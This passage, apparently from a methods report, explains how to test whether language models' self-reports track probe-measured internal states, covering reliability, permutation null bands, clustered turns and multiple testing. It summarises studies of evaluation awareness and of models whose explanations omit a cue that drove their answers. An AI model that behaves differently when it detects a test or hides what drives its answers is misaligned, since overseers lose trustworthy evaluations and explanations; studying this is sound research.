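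The formula is exact for Pearson's r but approximate for rho, because noise doesn't simply add to a rank. The error is small in ordinary cases. If the variables in the example are normally distributed, putting rank correlations into the formula predicts a rho of 0.256, while the correct value is 0.262. Psychologists apply the formula to ranks. For example, *The reliability paradox* uses it to correct Spearman correlations between tests of response control.

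Researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice and correlating the results. Sampled ratings can have very low reliability. In the earlier example of two conversations with expected ratings of 7.2 and 7.4, the variance between the conversations is 0.01 and the variance of a single draw is about 0.35. If a study contained only conversations like these two, in equal numbers, single ratings would have a reliability of about 0.03. Averaging 36 draws per conversation would raise it to 0.5.

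An expected rating has no sampling noise, so asking the identical question twice in the same context gives essentially the same number and a reliability near 1. This reliability estimate is misleading if a small change in wording changes how the conversations rank. The researcher has to decide which variation counts as noise and include it when estimating reliability, for example by correlating the ratings from two versions of the question. For the probe, the researcher could compare scores from two replies the model writes to the same message, although part of the difference may come from a real difference in state.

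Spearman also suggested running the formula backwards, dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) to estimate the true one. This correction is unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulates tests of people's ability to suppress a habitual response. The true correlation is 0.80, but the corrected values range from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction also assumes that the noise in the two measures is unrelated. If a study takes the rating and the probe score from the same token, a chance fluctuation can move both, which may raise the observed correlation rather than lower it. The correction would then inflate it further.

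### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

A study comparing models' self-descriptions with their behaviour shows how the ceiling helps to interpret a weak result. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wanted to know whether earlier questionnaires had failed to predict behaviour because they used human personality traits. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. He extracted five traits from the answers to the 240 items that used an agreement scale from 1 to 5. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all the replies on the five traits, and people rated 300 of them.

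Contreras used Pearson's r across the 25 models and, instead of a null band, bootstrap confidence intervals computed by resampling the models. The average correlation between self-description and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. To test whether noisy ratings had lowered the correlation, he repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and compared the averages. The reliabilities of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. The self-descriptions barely changed between the two halves of the 30 runs, so nearly all the unreliability limiting the correlation came from the human ratings.

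| Trait | Observed r | Reliability of human ratings | Highest observable r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

For verbosity, the observed correlation of 0.40 is most of the maximum that the ratings' reliability would allow, although its interval includes zero. For the other four traits, the correlations remain small after the correction. Guardedness is the most informative of these, because its human ratings were the most reliable and agreed well with the judges (r = 0.63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

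The ceiling depends on what Contreras counted as noise. He measured the stability of self-descriptions by repeating the same items. When he compared the agreement items with items that described a scenario and asked the model to choose a response, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (mean r = −0.07). If a difference in format counts as noise, the questionnaire is much less reliable than his correction assumes. The weak correlations would then suggest that the questionnaire measures how a model answers questions in one format, not that the model misdescribes a stable trait.

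Range effects appear in the study too. Every model rejected a deferential description of itself, so the deference scores ran only from 1.01 to 1.98. The scores were still reliable, with the two halves of the runs correlating at 0.965, but the narrow range left only small differences between models for behaviour to match. By contrast, Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover low, middle and high scores from the judges. On those replies, people and judges agreed at 0.78 for guardedness, compared with 0.63 when he used the judges' scores for all 2,500. The wider spread probably accounts for part of the increase, but people and judges were also rating the same replies, which could have raised the agreement too.

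Self-described responsiveness also correlated more strongly with the ratings of language-model judges (0.53) than with those of people (0.18). The difference was significant only in a single uncorrected test (p = 0.042), but it is a reason for caution about checking one model's self-report against another model's opinion. In an earlier version, Contreras had averaged the items without reversing those scored in the opposite direction. The faulty guardedness score correlated −0.42 with the correct one, and a positive result for guardedness disappeared once he fixed the error.

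None of this tests whether reports follow internal states. The correlation compared self-reports with other raters' judgments of behaviour, not with activations, and it ran across models instead of across one model's conversations. A model could misjudge how guarded it is compared with its competitors and still report accurately when it becomes more guarded than usual.

Answers to more specific questions can predict behaviour much better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a task, then had them do it in the same conversation. Within each model, they correlated answers and behaviour over about 54 runs with different settings. The average Pearson correlation was 0.40 for three tasks, which tested risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. For questions about broad human personality traits,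 the correlation was no more than 0.07 on the same tasks. However, the model could see its earlier answers while it acted. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply, which suggests the model had been following its earlier answers.

### Stated confidence in translations

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026), a study of machine translation, is closer to this report's test because it compares a verbal report with numbers from inside the model. It used translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had already marked the errors. The internal measures were the probability the model gave each token as it translated and the entropy of its next-token probabilities at that point.

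Marashian and colleagues obtained stated confidence in five ways. They asked the models to list doubtful passages, to give each word a number from 0 to 1, and to give each word one of six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They also asked for the numbers and the labels for each token. Across all methods, models and languages, Spearman's rho between stated confidence and the internal measures ranged from −0.14 to 0.19, where a positive value means agreement. Numbers for whole words agreed best, with rho averaging 0.13 in Aya23 and 0.16 to 0.17 in Llama3-70B. The bootstrap tests compared the methods with one another, and the paper gives no null band for the individual correlations.

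These data contain many ties. Every numerical answer was a multiple of 0.1, which allows at most 11 distinct values, and about 97% of Aya23's answers for words were multiples of 0.2. But ties can't explain correlations this low unless almost all the answers are the same. With only two distinct values, a perfect ordering would give a correlation below 0.2 only if nearly 99% of the answers were the same.

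An example from the paper suggests a better explanation, which is that token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether a translation is right, even when the model's self-report is accurate. Aya23 or Llama3-70B (the example doesn't identify which) translated "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian as "My fields are being irrigated". Asked about each part, the model reported being very certain of "my fields" and very uncertain of the verb, exactly as the human annotators had judged. Yet rho between its confidence and its token probabilities was −0.577. The first of the verb's four tokens had a probability of only 0.174, but the other three were around 0.9, because the beginning of a word largely determines the rest. The first token of the sentence, which was correct, had the lowest probability of all, 0.086. The paper also mistakenly prints the shortcut formula for rho, which would give −0.375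 with these ties. The researchers evidently computed the reported figure from averaged ranks, which is the correct method.

More generally, token probability is a flawed measure of confidence because it reflects competition between wordings, while the question was about errors. If "big" and "large" are both correct, each may get a probability of about one half. Both kinds of measure were about equally poor at detecting the annotated errors, and two weak indicators of the same thing need not correlate much. If each correlated 0.2 with correctness and they had nothing else in common, the expected correlation between them would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

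The design also gave the models little opportunity to report on themselves. To avoid biasing the judgement, Marashian and colleagues asked about confidence in a separate prompt, which attributed the translation to "an LLM" without saying that it was the model's own. The model therefore had to assess a finished text as any reader would, without access to its activations from the translation. The low correlations show that stated confidence is a poor substitute for token probability in this setting, but not whether a model could report its uncertainty while it is still translating.

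## How a null band is built

A correlation of 0.15 between a model's ratings and its probe scores may be due to chance. To check, researchers usually shuffle the ratings to build a null band, which estimates how large a correlation chance alone would produce from the same data.

### The permutation test step by step

1. Compute rho between the ratings and the probe scores.
2. Shuffle the ratings and leave the probe scores in place, so that each score gets the rating of a randomly chosen conversation.
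3. Compute rho for the shuffled pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the M shuffled values as the edges of the null band.
6. Count the shuffled values at least as extreme as the observed one. Call this count b and compute p = (b + 1) ÷ (M + 1).

In the eight-conversation example with a rho of 0.83, the ratings have only 40,320 possible orders, so all of them can be checked. Rho is 0.83 or more in 310 orders and −0.83 or less in another 310, so p is 620 ÷ 40,320, or 0.015. The null band runs from −0.71 to 0.71. Forty ratings have too many orders to list, so researchers draw shuffles at random. If 14 of 999 shuffles are as extreme as the observed rho, p is 15 ÷ 1,000, or 0.015.

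The 1 in the formula counts the observed order. If ratings and scores are unrelated, the observed rho is equally likely to take any place among all M + 1 values, so the chance that b or fewer of the shuffled values are as extreme is (b + 1) ÷ (M + 1). Many researchers have divided b by M instead, and *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) calculates how often this produces false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, b ÷ M passes the test whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles the false-positive rate is almost right, at 5.1%, but some p-values are exactly zero, and a zero remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. In the paper's example, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would report about 30 such zeros even if no gene had any effect. *Exact testing with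 random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the observed order. Repeated orders make p slightly too large, which makes false positives less likely.

The formula also limits how small p can be. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested whether probes on five sets of representations could predict annotated states of mind. The statistics were R² and a classification score, and the null came from 200 shuffles of the labels. No shuffle did as well as the real labels, so all five sets got the same p-value, 1 ÷ 201, or 0.00498, which is the smallest possible with 200 shuffles. The p-values therefore can't show which representation was best or by how much.

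More shuffles don't help if the data allow only a few distinct arrangements. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested whether the directions that change a model's behaviour cluster apart from those that change its self-reports. The labels on these directions allowed 21 distinct arrangements, so p could not fall below 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048. A companion check had only three arrangements, so the lowest possible p was one third, and every model got that value.

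Tied ratings cause the same problem. In the earlier example of six 7s and two 8s in perfect order, rho is 0.76. The two 8s can be arranged among the eight conversations in only 28 ways, and one other arrangement gives a rho of −0.76, so p is 2 ÷ 28, or 0.07. Eight conversations with these ratings therefore cannot give a rho outside the band.

### One side or two

Step 6 counts shuffled values that are extreme in either direction. If the researcher fixed the probe's sign in advance, only a positive correlation supports the claim that reports follow states, so a one-sided test fits the question better. That test counts only shuffled values at or above the observed rho, and its 5% cutoff is the 95th percentile of the null distribution. With 40 independent conversations, the cutoff falls from 0.31 to 0.26. Choosing the side after seeing the sign of rho doubles the false-positive rate to 10%.

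### The band is not a confidence interval

A null band is centred on zero, whereas a confidence interval lies around the observed rho and covers the true correlations compatible with it. If rho is 0.4 in 40 conversations, the null band runs from −0.31 to 0.31 and the 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Chance matching is then a poor explanation for the result, but the true correlation could be weak or strong. Shuffling to build a null band separates each report from its own measurement, whereas the bootstrap confidence intervals in the studies by Contreras and by Marashian and colleagues come from resampling whole cases, which keeps the two together.

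### What the shuffle assumes

A shuffle is valid if the data are exchangeable, which means that under the null hypothesis every shuffled order is as probable as the observed one. Separate conversations usually meet this condition, but turns within the same conversation usually don't, so shuffling them makes the band too narrow.

Otherwise the test assumes little. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains that without ties, the null distribution of Spearman's rho is the same whatever distributions the values came from. The researcher can also transform either column in a way that depends on the data, for instance by standardising the probe scores, as long as the transformation does not depend on how the values are paired.

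The null hypothesis is that the two columns are independent, which *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) distinguishes from a correlation of zero. Suppose each rating's rank is as far from the middle as its probe score's rank, but is above or below the middle at random. The true rho is zero, although the ratings depend on the scores. Rho then varies so much between samples that it falls outside the 95% band about 14% of the time. Rejecting independence is correct in those cases, but concluding that ratings rise with scores would be wrong. To correct for this, the paper divides rho by an estimate of its standard error before shuffling, which brings the false-positive rate for a zero correlation back to 5% in large samples.

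### How wide the band is

For independent cases, the half-width of the 95% band is approximately:

1.96 ÷ √(n − 1)

The formula 1.96 ÷ √(n − 1) follows from the variance of a shuffled correlation. If we subtract the average from each column of ranks and rescale the column so that its squares add up to 1, rho is the sum of the n products of paired values. Its variance is the average of this sum's square over all shuffles. The squared products contribute 1 ÷ n to that average and the cross terms contribute 1 ÷ (n(n − 1)), which add up to exactly 1 ÷ (n − 1), with or without ties. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which the null distribution approaches as n grows. For eight cases the formula gives 0.74, close to the exact edge of 0.71.

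| Independent cases | Half-width of band | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 194 | 0.14 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 98% |

The last column is the test's power, the probability that the observed correlation falls outside the band when a true correlation exists. The usual target is 80%. To find the sample size, statisticians convert the true correlation r with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), because z has a nearly normal sampling distribution with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 3). A correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.203, so the required number of cases for Pearson's r is ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.203)² + 3, or about 194. Spearman's rho needs about ten more cases. A one-sided test needs about 154.

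If the true correlation is 0.2, a study with 40 conversations will miss it about three times in four. Unreliable measures make a correlation even harder to detect. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 cases, but if the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation shrinks to 0.27, which takes about 102 cases to detect. A rho inside the band may therefore mean only that the sample was small.

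### Supporting a claim of no association

A researcher needs an equivalence test to argue that reports don't meaningfully track an internal measure. She decides in advance on the smallest correlation that would matter, say 0.2, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one against each limit.

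Suppose rho is 0.05, well inside the null band. With 40 conversations, the 90% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so a meaningful correlation remains possible. With 400, it runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, so the researcher can say that any correlation is smaller than 0.2 in either direction. If the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 211 conversations for an 80% chance that the interval falls entirely within ±0.2, and about 854 if the limits are ±0.1.

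Researchers can disagree about where to set the limits, and measurement noise complicates the choice. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.37, so limits of ±0.2 on the observed scale do not rule out a moderate relation between the model's stable reports and its stable states. Ruling that out requires narrower limits or better measurements.

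### Breaking a different link

A shuffle of the pairings leaves open why the reports and scores are related. Other nulls break different links and so exclude different explanations.

| Null | What the researcher scrambles | What beating it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings | Which report goes with which probe score | The two columns are unrelated |
| Swapped probes | Which probe goes with which concept | A probe for another concept would do as well |
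| Random directions | The direction of the probe | Almost any direction would do as well |
| Refitted probes | The labels on the texts used to fit the probe | The fitting procedure would give the same result without the concept |

Swapping in another concept's probe tests whether a rating is specific to its concept. If a model rates everything higher when a conversation goes well, its happiness ratings may follow an interest probe as closely as a happiness probe. In the later version of their paper, Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating's association with its own probe to its strongest association with any of the other three. They used standardised coefficients from a mixed model instead of rho, and took the scores at the token where the answer starts. On average, the association with the rating's own probe was 0.08 lower than the strongest of the others.

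A probe compared with the best of three others will usually lose even if all four are equally good, so this result alone doesn't show that the ratings failed. They therefore shuffled the four probes among the four concepts within each model to see what difference chance would produce. The observed average was above the resulting 95% band (p = 0.013), so the ratings were specific, but only to a small degree. A rating's own probe had the strongest association in 9 of 32 cases, compared with 8 expected from random assignment. In the 8B LLaMA model, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with its own.

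To build a random-direction control, the researcher draws each entry of a vector from a normal distribution, rescales the vector to length 1, scores the activations along it and correlates those scores with the unshuffled reports. In a space of several thousand dimensions, such a vector is almost at right angles to the fitted probe. Because the reports stay paired with their activations, the null keeps any general relation between them, such as a shared dependence on topic, that shuffling would remove. A stricter version draws vectors with the same covariance as the activations, so they point more often along the directions where the activations vary most.

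### Evaluation awareness in six models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models that represent a prompt as a test also mention that it is one, and used random directions as a comparison. They examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested ordinary use or an evaluation. At each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while random directions stayed near 0.5.

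The verbal scores came from three replies that each model wrote to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought someone was testing or watching it. Spearman's rho between these scores and the probe scores at the last token of the prompt stayed below 0.19 in absolute value across all models and layers.

As a baseline, Heidari and colleagues drew one random direction per layer in each of ten runs and kept the largest absolute correlation. It makes sense to compare this with the probe's own largest value, because the highest of many layers' correlations can be large by chance. Only two of the six models exceeded their baseline, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). These results are weak evidence. A probe no better than a random direction would exceed all ten runs about once in eleven tries,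 and if the models were independent, two or more of the six would do so about 10% of the time. The peaks are also absolute values, so they don't show the sign of the correlation. Low probe scores stand for evaluation in this study, so awareness should produce a negative rho, and a positive peak would count against the hypothesis.

Shuffled pairings would have given a more favourable result. For 1,000 independent prompts, the band at a single layer is about ±0.06. The correlation of 0.188 is far outside it, but the best random direction for the same model, at 0.134, is also outside it. The largest of several hundred chance correlations would be around 0.10, so the search over layers and runs explains much of the 0.134 but perhaps not all. The rest may reflect differences between prompts. Some of the benchmark's scenarios, such as a reporter asking for a second confirmation, invite remarks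 about testing, and many directions in the activations would carry information about such differences.

Ties also partly explain the low correlations. For every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored 0. In Nemotron3-49B, only about 5 of 3,000 replies scored above 0, so even a perfect ordering would give a rho of about 0.07. In Gemma4-31B, the maximum possible rho is about 0.20. Heidari and colleagues argue that a probe that captured what drives such remarks would produce a clearly nonzero rho even with most scores at zero. This is reasonable for Qwen3-32B, where the observed rho of 0.188 is almost half the maximum of 0.39, but not for Nemotron3-49B.

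They repeated the analysis with a judge that scored replies from 0 to 100. It gave positive scores to more than half of the replies from the final Olmo models, which raises the maximum possible rho to about 0.85, but the observed correlations still did not exceed 0.17. However, this judge often gave high scores to replies that did not explicitly mention evaluation. Among 80 replies that it rated 75 or higher and the stricter judge rated 0, only four did so, and most of the others discussed the role or instructions in the prompt. The study therefore shows that, on these prompts, the probe predicts remarks about testing poorly, but it has no measure of such remarks that is both accurate and varied enough to show a close relation.

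### Refitting the probe on shuffled labels

The fitting procedure can produce an effect by itself, and random directions don't control for this because they are not fitted. A researcher can control for it by shuffling the happy and sad labels on the training replies, fitting a new probe in exactly the same way, and computing its correlation with the ratings. Repeating this gives a null distribution of correlations from probes that were fitted like the real one but with shuffled labels.

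Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how much this can matter, although the statistic is an intervention's effect rather than a correlation. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a certain option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

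He fitted directions that predicted which option the cue named, erased the part of the activations along them, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at the start of the explanation. On his scale, 0 is no change and 1 is the change that a different cue would cause. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95), and erasing them had an effect of 0.0028 (confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). In all three runs, this effect was larger than that of erasing a covariance-matched random direction, even though erasing the random direction removed about 1.9 times as much of the activations.

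Directions fitted the same way but with scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to accept an effect as specific only if the upper confidence limit of this share was below 50%. With the covariance-matched control alone, he would have had no reason to reject the result. The scrambled directions probably reproduced so much of the effect because he built them from the same differences between activations under different cues, so they could track what changes when any cue changes without tracking the particular option.

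This makes the refitted null strict, sometimes too strict for a two-way contrast such as happy and sad. Shuffling the labels leaves the happy and sad replies in the training data. If a random split of 40 replies puts 12 happy ones in one group and 8 in the other, the refitted probe keeps a fifth of the original difference in happiness. If happiness is also the largest difference among the replies, the refitted probe can point in nearly the same direction as the real one, or nearly the opposite direction. A good probe may then fail to beat the null, so it helps to report the cosine between the real probe and the refitted ones.

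When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is "not established", because the model may use the cue in a way the intervention didn't touch. He also sets an equivalence limit of ±0.10 and treats a null direction's effect as practically zero if its 95% interval lies within that limit. Every null direction met this condition, but the real cue effect of 0.0028 would too, so the limit is far too wide to distinguish that effect from zero.

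### A statistic that ignores who said what

Shuffling can also show that a statistic could never have measured what it was meant to measure. Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, studied self-reports from people. In the main sample, 189 participants completed a clinical interview and 25 questionnaire items on depression and post-traumatic stress. A language model scored how strongly each person's speech supported or contradicted each item, which gave 25 speech scores to compare with 25 answers for each person.

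Lin computed how strongly each pair of items correlated across people, first using the speech scores and then using the questionnaire answers. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.33. When he gave each participant's answers to someone else, the agreement was still exactly 0.33, because moving whole answer sheets between people only reorders the rows, and the correlation between two items, such as poor sleep and low mood, doesn't depend on row order. The statistic can therefore show that speech and self-report organise symptoms in a similar way, but not that a participant's answers match their own speech.

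With each person's speech matched to their own answers, depression scores from speech correlated 0.54 with the questionnaire totals, and general distress in speech correlated 0.49 with general distress in the answers (both Pearson). Over 1,000 shuffles of the participants, 95% of the correlations for each measure lay between −0.15 and 0.14, close to the ±0.14 the formula gives for 189 cases.

Item wording alone can make the two sets of correlations agree, without any information about individuals. Two items about sleep match the same parts of an interview, so their speech scores rise together whatever the speaker's symptoms are. People also tend to answer similar questions similarly. When Lin adjusted for wording, the agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.03 for a scoring method based on text similarity.

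Research on language models could have the same problem. Suppose a researcher finds that a model's ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity correlate with one another in much the same pattern as the four probe scores. That pattern would be identical if every set of ratings were matched to the wrong conversation. To test whether reports track states, she has to correlate each rating with the probe score from the same conversation.

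Comparing patterns can still show how a set of reports is organised, but the null has to come from shuffling the items instead of the people. Lin used such a test to look for agreement between speech and self-report beyond what the wording explained, and found no significant agreement. In his simulations with 189 people, the test detected strong agreement of this kind 94% of the time but moderate agreement only 15% of the time, so it could easily have missed moderate agreement.

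## When the null band is too narrow

Shuffling single turns treats each pair of rating and probe score as independent of the others. If the pairs depend on one another, chance alone produces larger correlations than appear in the shuffled data, and a researcher will mistake some of them for tracking. She will make the same mistake if she computes many correlations and compares the largest with a band meant for a single correlation.

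### Turns from the same conversation

Forty conversations of ten turns each give 400 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the null band would be about ±0.10. But a cheerful conversation tends to stay cheerful, so its ten turns repeat much of the same information. The intraclass correlation measures this repetition as the share of a variable's variance that lies between conversations, which equals the correlation between two turns of the same conversation.

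To see how this affects the band, standardise the ratings and the scores, so that r is the average of n products, one per turn. If ratings and scores are unrelated, each product averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Products from different conversations are independent, but two products from the same conversation have a covariance equal to the intraclass correlation of the ratings times that of the scores. Each turn shares its conversation with m − 1 others, which gives:

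variance of r ≈ (1 + (m − 1) × ICC of ratings × ICC of scores) ÷ n

With ten turns and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5 in both variables, the inflation factor is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. The 400 pairs are equivalent to about 123 independent ones, and the correct band is ±0.18. When no correlation exists, a researcher who uses ±0.10 will find a significant one 28% of the time.

| ICC of both variables | Inflation factor | Effective cases | Correct half-width | False positives with ±0.10 |
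|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 294 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 123 | 0.18 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 6.76 | 59 | 0.26 | 45% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.31 | 54% |

Because the formula multiplies the two intraclass correlations, clustering in only one variable does not reduce the effective sample size. When both variables are clustered, running more conversations helps much more than making each one longer. With 100 turns instead of ten and the same intraclass correlations of 0.5, the 4,000 pairs are equivalent to about 155 independent ones, and adding more turns cannot raise this above 160.

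The simplest remedy is to average the probe scores and ratings within each conversation and correlate the 40 pairs of averages, using the band of ±0.31. This only tests whether happier conversations get higher ratings. A model could pass even if its ratings didn't track changes during a conversation, and the correlation between conversations can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within them. Suppose one conversation has probe scores of 1, 2 and 3 and ratings of 3, 2 and 1, and another has scores of 4, 5 and 6 and ratings of 6, 5 and 4. Rho is 0.54 over all six turns but −1 within each conversation.

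A researcher who wants to use every turn can shuffle whole conversations instead. She keeps each conversation's ten ratings together and in order, and pairs them with the ten probe scores of a randomly chosen conversation. The shuffled data then have the same clustering as the real data, so the null distribution has the right width. If the conversations differ in length, she has to shuffle among those with the same number of turns.

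### Neighbouring turns and slow signals

Nearby turns usually resemble each other more than distant ones. This autocorrelation makes the null band too narrow even for a single long conversation. If each value depends on the past only through the one before it, and the correlations between neighbouring turns are a for the ratings and b for the scores, the inflation factor is about (1 + ab) ÷ (1 − ab). With a and b both at 0.9, a conversation of 400 turns is equivalent to about 42 independent cases.

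Neuroscientists have the same problem when they test whether brain activity follows speech. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues examined it in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), using electrical signals recorded at the scalps of 121 people listening to a story in Flemish. They used these signals to reconstruct features of the speech, such as its envelope (the rise and fall of its loudness). They then computed Pearson's r between the reconstructed and real features over short windows and built null distributions in four ways.

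Shuffling the time samples gave by far the narrowest null. A null that is too narrow makes a test liberal, meaning it declares too many results significant. A speech envelope and its reconstruction both change slowly, so they can rise together for a while by chance. A shuffled envelope jumps from sample to sample, so its products with the smooth reconstruction cancel out. The shuffle therefore tests whether the brain signal follows speech better than it follows a jumble of loudness values, which is not a useful comparison.

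A circular shift keeps the order by sliding the whole feature along in time and moving the samples that fall off the end to the beginning. But a small shift barely changes a slow signal. In the data of Geirnaert and colleagues, this produced a null distribution with an average above zero and a second peak at high correlations. They would have needed at least 4.25 minutes of signal to get 100 shifts far enough apart to be independent, but their windows were seconds long. A ten-turn conversation is also short and allows only nine shifts. Geirnaert and colleagues' third method, phase scrambling, builds an artificial signal that has the original's mix of slow and fast changes but none of its sudden onsets.

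They settled on misalignment, which pairs the reconstruction with a real stretch of speech from another part of the recording. The counterpart for language models is to shuffle whole conversations, pairing one conversation's ratings with another's probe scores. This assumes the conversations are interchangeable. If half are casual chats and half are arguments, the researcher can shuffle within each kind to check that the result doesn't depend on the difference between them.

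Six long conversations can be arranged in only 720 ways, too few to locate the edge of a null band precisely. Geirnaert and colleagues offer a partial solution for short recordings. They apply Fisher's transformation to the null correlations, estimate their spread and read the threshold off a normal curve. In their data, the actual false-positive rate was usually between 4.5% and 5.5% when the nominal rate was 5%. But six conversations still give a poor estimate of the spread.

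### Shared drift

Ratings and probe scores can also correlate because both change over the course of every conversation. Suppose each equals a common trend plus its own independent noise, and the trend and the two noises each have a variance of 1. The ratings and the scores then each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is the variance of the trend, which is 1. Their correlation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 2), or 0.5, even though the ratings have no other link to the scores.

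| Shuffle | Centre of null | Approximate null band |
|---|---|---|
| Single turns across all conversations | 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Whole conversations, turn order intact | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

These figures are for Pearson's r with 40 conversations of ten turns, and rho would be slightly lower. Shuffling single turns removes the trend along with any other link between ratings and probe scores, so the observed 0.5 looks like overwhelming evidence. When the researcher shuffles whole conversations, a third-turn rating is always paired with a third-turn probe score, so the trend remains and the observed 0.5 falls in the middle of the band. Only a correlation of about 0.6 or higher would suggest a link beyond the trend.

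Such trends are plausible. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves and with one another. They report that conversations settle into stable patterns of behaviour whatever the topic. If ratings and activations both move towards such a pattern, they share a trend. A probe's readings can also drift when the state it is meant to measure hasn't changed. Martorell and Bianchi fitted their probes to replies from single-turn exchanges and acknowledge that the probes may be less accurate in long conversations.

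Geirnaert and colleagues propose that a null distribution of correlations should average zero, which conflicts with a null centred on 0.5. Their rule suits the hypothesis that two signals are entirely unrelated. Shuffling whole conversations tests a different hypothesis, that ratings and scores are unrelated apart from what the turn number explains. To centre the null on zero for this hypothesis, the researcher can compute rho across the 40 conversations separately for each turn and average the ten values. The trend is constant at any one turn, so it cannot contribute to these correlations. Martorell and Bianchi also adjust for the turn in their later version.

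Discounting the trend may also discard real evidence. If a model becomes happier as a conversation goes on and reports this accurately, much of the correlation will come from the trend, and the stricter null will discount it. The data can't distinguish this model from one that gives higher ratings only because the conversation has gone on longer. A better design would make the state rise in some conversations and fall in others, so that turn number no longer predicts it.

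### Searching for a correlation

When self-reports and internal states are uncorrelated, a single test has a 5% chance of falling outside its null band. If a researcher tests 20 layers and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting only the best layer would then produce a false positive more often than not.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests on 40 independent conversations, this widens each band from ±0.31 to about ±0.48, which makes even one false positive unlikely but hides many real correlations. A researcher who can tolerate a few false positives among many results can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results she declares significant. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values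 from smallest to largest and compares each one with 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests.

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so she accepts the first three, including the second, which exceeds its limit. With Bonferroni, she would accept only the first. Either correction works only if she counts every test she ran, including those she left out of the paper.

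Bonferroni is too strict when the tests overlap. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 20 layers may amount to only three or four independent tests, and nobody knows the exact number. A null of maxima accounts for the overlap without an estimate of that number. For each shuffle of the ratings, the researcher computes the correlation for every layer with the same shuffled ratings and keeps only the largest. She then compares the largest observed correlation with the distribution of these maxima. The threshold would be no higher than for one test if all the layers gave the same scores, and close to Bonferroni's if they were independent. Heidari and colleagues applied the same idea when they kept the largest correlation from each run of random directions.

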